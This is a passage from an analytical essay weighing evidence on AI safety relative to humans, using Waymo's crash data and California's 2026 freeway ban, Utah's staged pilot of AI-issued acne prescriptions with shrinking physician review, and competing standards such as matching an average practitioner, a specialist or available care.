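Waymo's driverless cars provide an unusually large comparison of harm caused by AI and by human drivers. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million miles driven up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

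An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, though the gap was smaller. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. The two analyses covered different distances and may have counted different kinds of crash. An average can also hide worse results in some cities, and the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin was an exception.

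On November 11, 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. In a separate incident, another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

The crash rate and the ban are compatible. The crash rate is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the roads where the cars have mostly driven, but much weaker evidence about freeway construction zones. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo has used freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas. Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in California only in November 2025, and suspended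 them nationwide for part of 2026. Most of the 270 million miles were therefore probably driven on other roads, and a dangerous response to a rare freeway closure would hardly change the overall crash rate.

The closure incidents show a specific fault that could hurt someone, such as a road worker. They didn't add to the injury rate because nobody was injured, so regulators need to count near misses separately. Three cars made the same mistake at the same closure, as they would if they shared a fault. Waymo had taken corrective action after similar incidents in May, but its cars kept entering construction zones, so the fault was harder to fix than some shared errors are.

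However, the incidents don't show that Waymo's cars are worse than people at handling closures. Human drivers also enter closed lanes by mistake, and a comparison would need to include how often they do so on the same kind of road.

The ban shows that California judged the cars' fitness separately for each setting. The cars can still drive on city streets, where Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week. Waymo responded to the ban by pausing driverless freeway rides in every state, but it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

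Sataua also interviewed Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT. He points out that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so miles driven by an older version are weaker evidence about the current one. He also notes that remote staff help cars that run into problems. The crash rate therefore depends on both the cars and those staff, and it could rise if Waymo employed fewer of them per car.

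### Utah's staged pilot

Utah is letting an AI prescribe acne treatments while physicians gradually reduce their checks. The state approved the system, made by Nolla Health, in October 2026. It can issue a patient's first prescription without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments that go on the skin. The pilot will last a year, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

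| Patients | What a physician reviews |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Decisions already made |
| After the 500th | A weekly sample |

The pilot gives the AI a narrow job, so it is much easier to infer from its performance on tasks whether it can do that job. Evaluators need to show only that the AI can choose safely from a short list, not that it can replace a dermatologist. A bad choice of cream is also less likely to do lasting damage than a bad choice of heart drug. But the AI still has to ask the right questions, since some acne creams are unsuitable in pregnancy, and it has to recognise when a rash isn't acne.

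The stages protect patients but don't provide much data on rare harm. If physicians found no harmful prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% by the rule of three, and 500 patients without a harmful prescription would lower that limit only to 0.6%. After that, if 1% of prescriptions were harmful and a physician checked 20 a week, finding one would take five or six weeks on average.

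A change to the AI after the 500th patient could therefore introduce a fault that weekly checks might not catch for some time. Returning to full review after every major update would reduce that risk. The reviews also lack a human baseline, because they measure how often physicians object to the AI's prescriptions but not how often they would object to another doctor's. Mixing in some unlabelled prescriptions from doctors would provide that baseline, at least for reviews done after the decision.

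ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Utah has added two other pilots, for prescription refills and for pelvic floor care plans. Good results for acne would be weak evidence for either, because they involve different patients and possible mistakes.

### What standard should AI have to meet?

Even with all of this evidence, the accounting firm or a regulator must decide how good the AI has to be. Collins noted that people tend to compare AI with an idealised professional when they discuss replacing one. Most serious proposals use a more specific standard.

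One option is to require AI to match the average practitioner. Society already trusts average practitioners with the work, so it seems inconsistent to reject an AI that does it equally well and costs less. But the average includes some very poor work, and clients whose accountant is better than most would lose by switching to an AI that was only average.

Requiring AI to match a specialist makes sense when it would take a specialist's place. A patient with a puzzling tumour shouldn't get an AI that is only as good as a family doctor if an oncologist is available. But applying this standard everywhere would prohibit a lot of useful work. Family doctors are allowed to treat rashes even though dermatologists are better at it, and most people with a rash benefit from this.

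Others would compare AI with the care people can actually get, which may come from an overworked clinical officer or may not exist. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month, so it may attract people who would never have paid to see a doctor. But a cheap service also attracts people who do have a doctor. In a hypothetical town, 1,000 people develop a skin problem each year. Serious harm follows in 2% of cases treated by a doctor, 4% of those treated by an AI and 10% of those left untreated.

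| Who uses the AI | Harmed among the 400 with a doctor | Harmed among the 600 without | Total harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 | 60 | 68 |
| Everybody | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Only people without a doctor | 8 | 24 | 32 |

Giving everybody the AI prevents 28 injuries but doubles the harm among people who had a doctor. Offering it only to people without a doctor gives the best result, but may be hard to enforce. The figures could also change, because a town with a cheap AI might stop trying to recruit doctors. Doing better than no care is a low standard, as NOHARM's do-nothing comparator showed, so it shouldn't become the permanent one for poor communities.

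Reimer would demand more than any of these standards as robotaxis expand. He accepts human drivers as a reasonable starting point but says the cars have to become "magnitudes safer". Shared faults are a good reason for a higher standard, since one bad update could affect every car in a fleet. Uncertainty about software that keeps changing is another, because cars that appear far safer than human drivers could still be safer even if some of the evidence is wrong.

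A very high bar can also lead to more injuries. If "magnitudes" means at least ten times as safe, the cars need to have at least 90% fewer crashes than people. By Waymo's own figures, they have 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injuries, which meets that standard, but only 82% fewer that cause any injury, which doesn't. Keeping the cars off every road until they met the standard for both would leave many of the miles they could have driven to human drivers, who have more than five times as many injury crashes per mile.

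The standard an AI must meet could instead rise with the number of people who depend on it. While physicians are checking the first 500 acne patients, an AI that is about as good as the care they could otherwise get is a reasonable risk, because a hidden fault can affect only a few hundred people. If the same AI served five million people, a fault affecting 1% of them would reach 50,000, so there should be evidence that it clearly outperforms doctors and that its mistakes can be found and corrected quickly.
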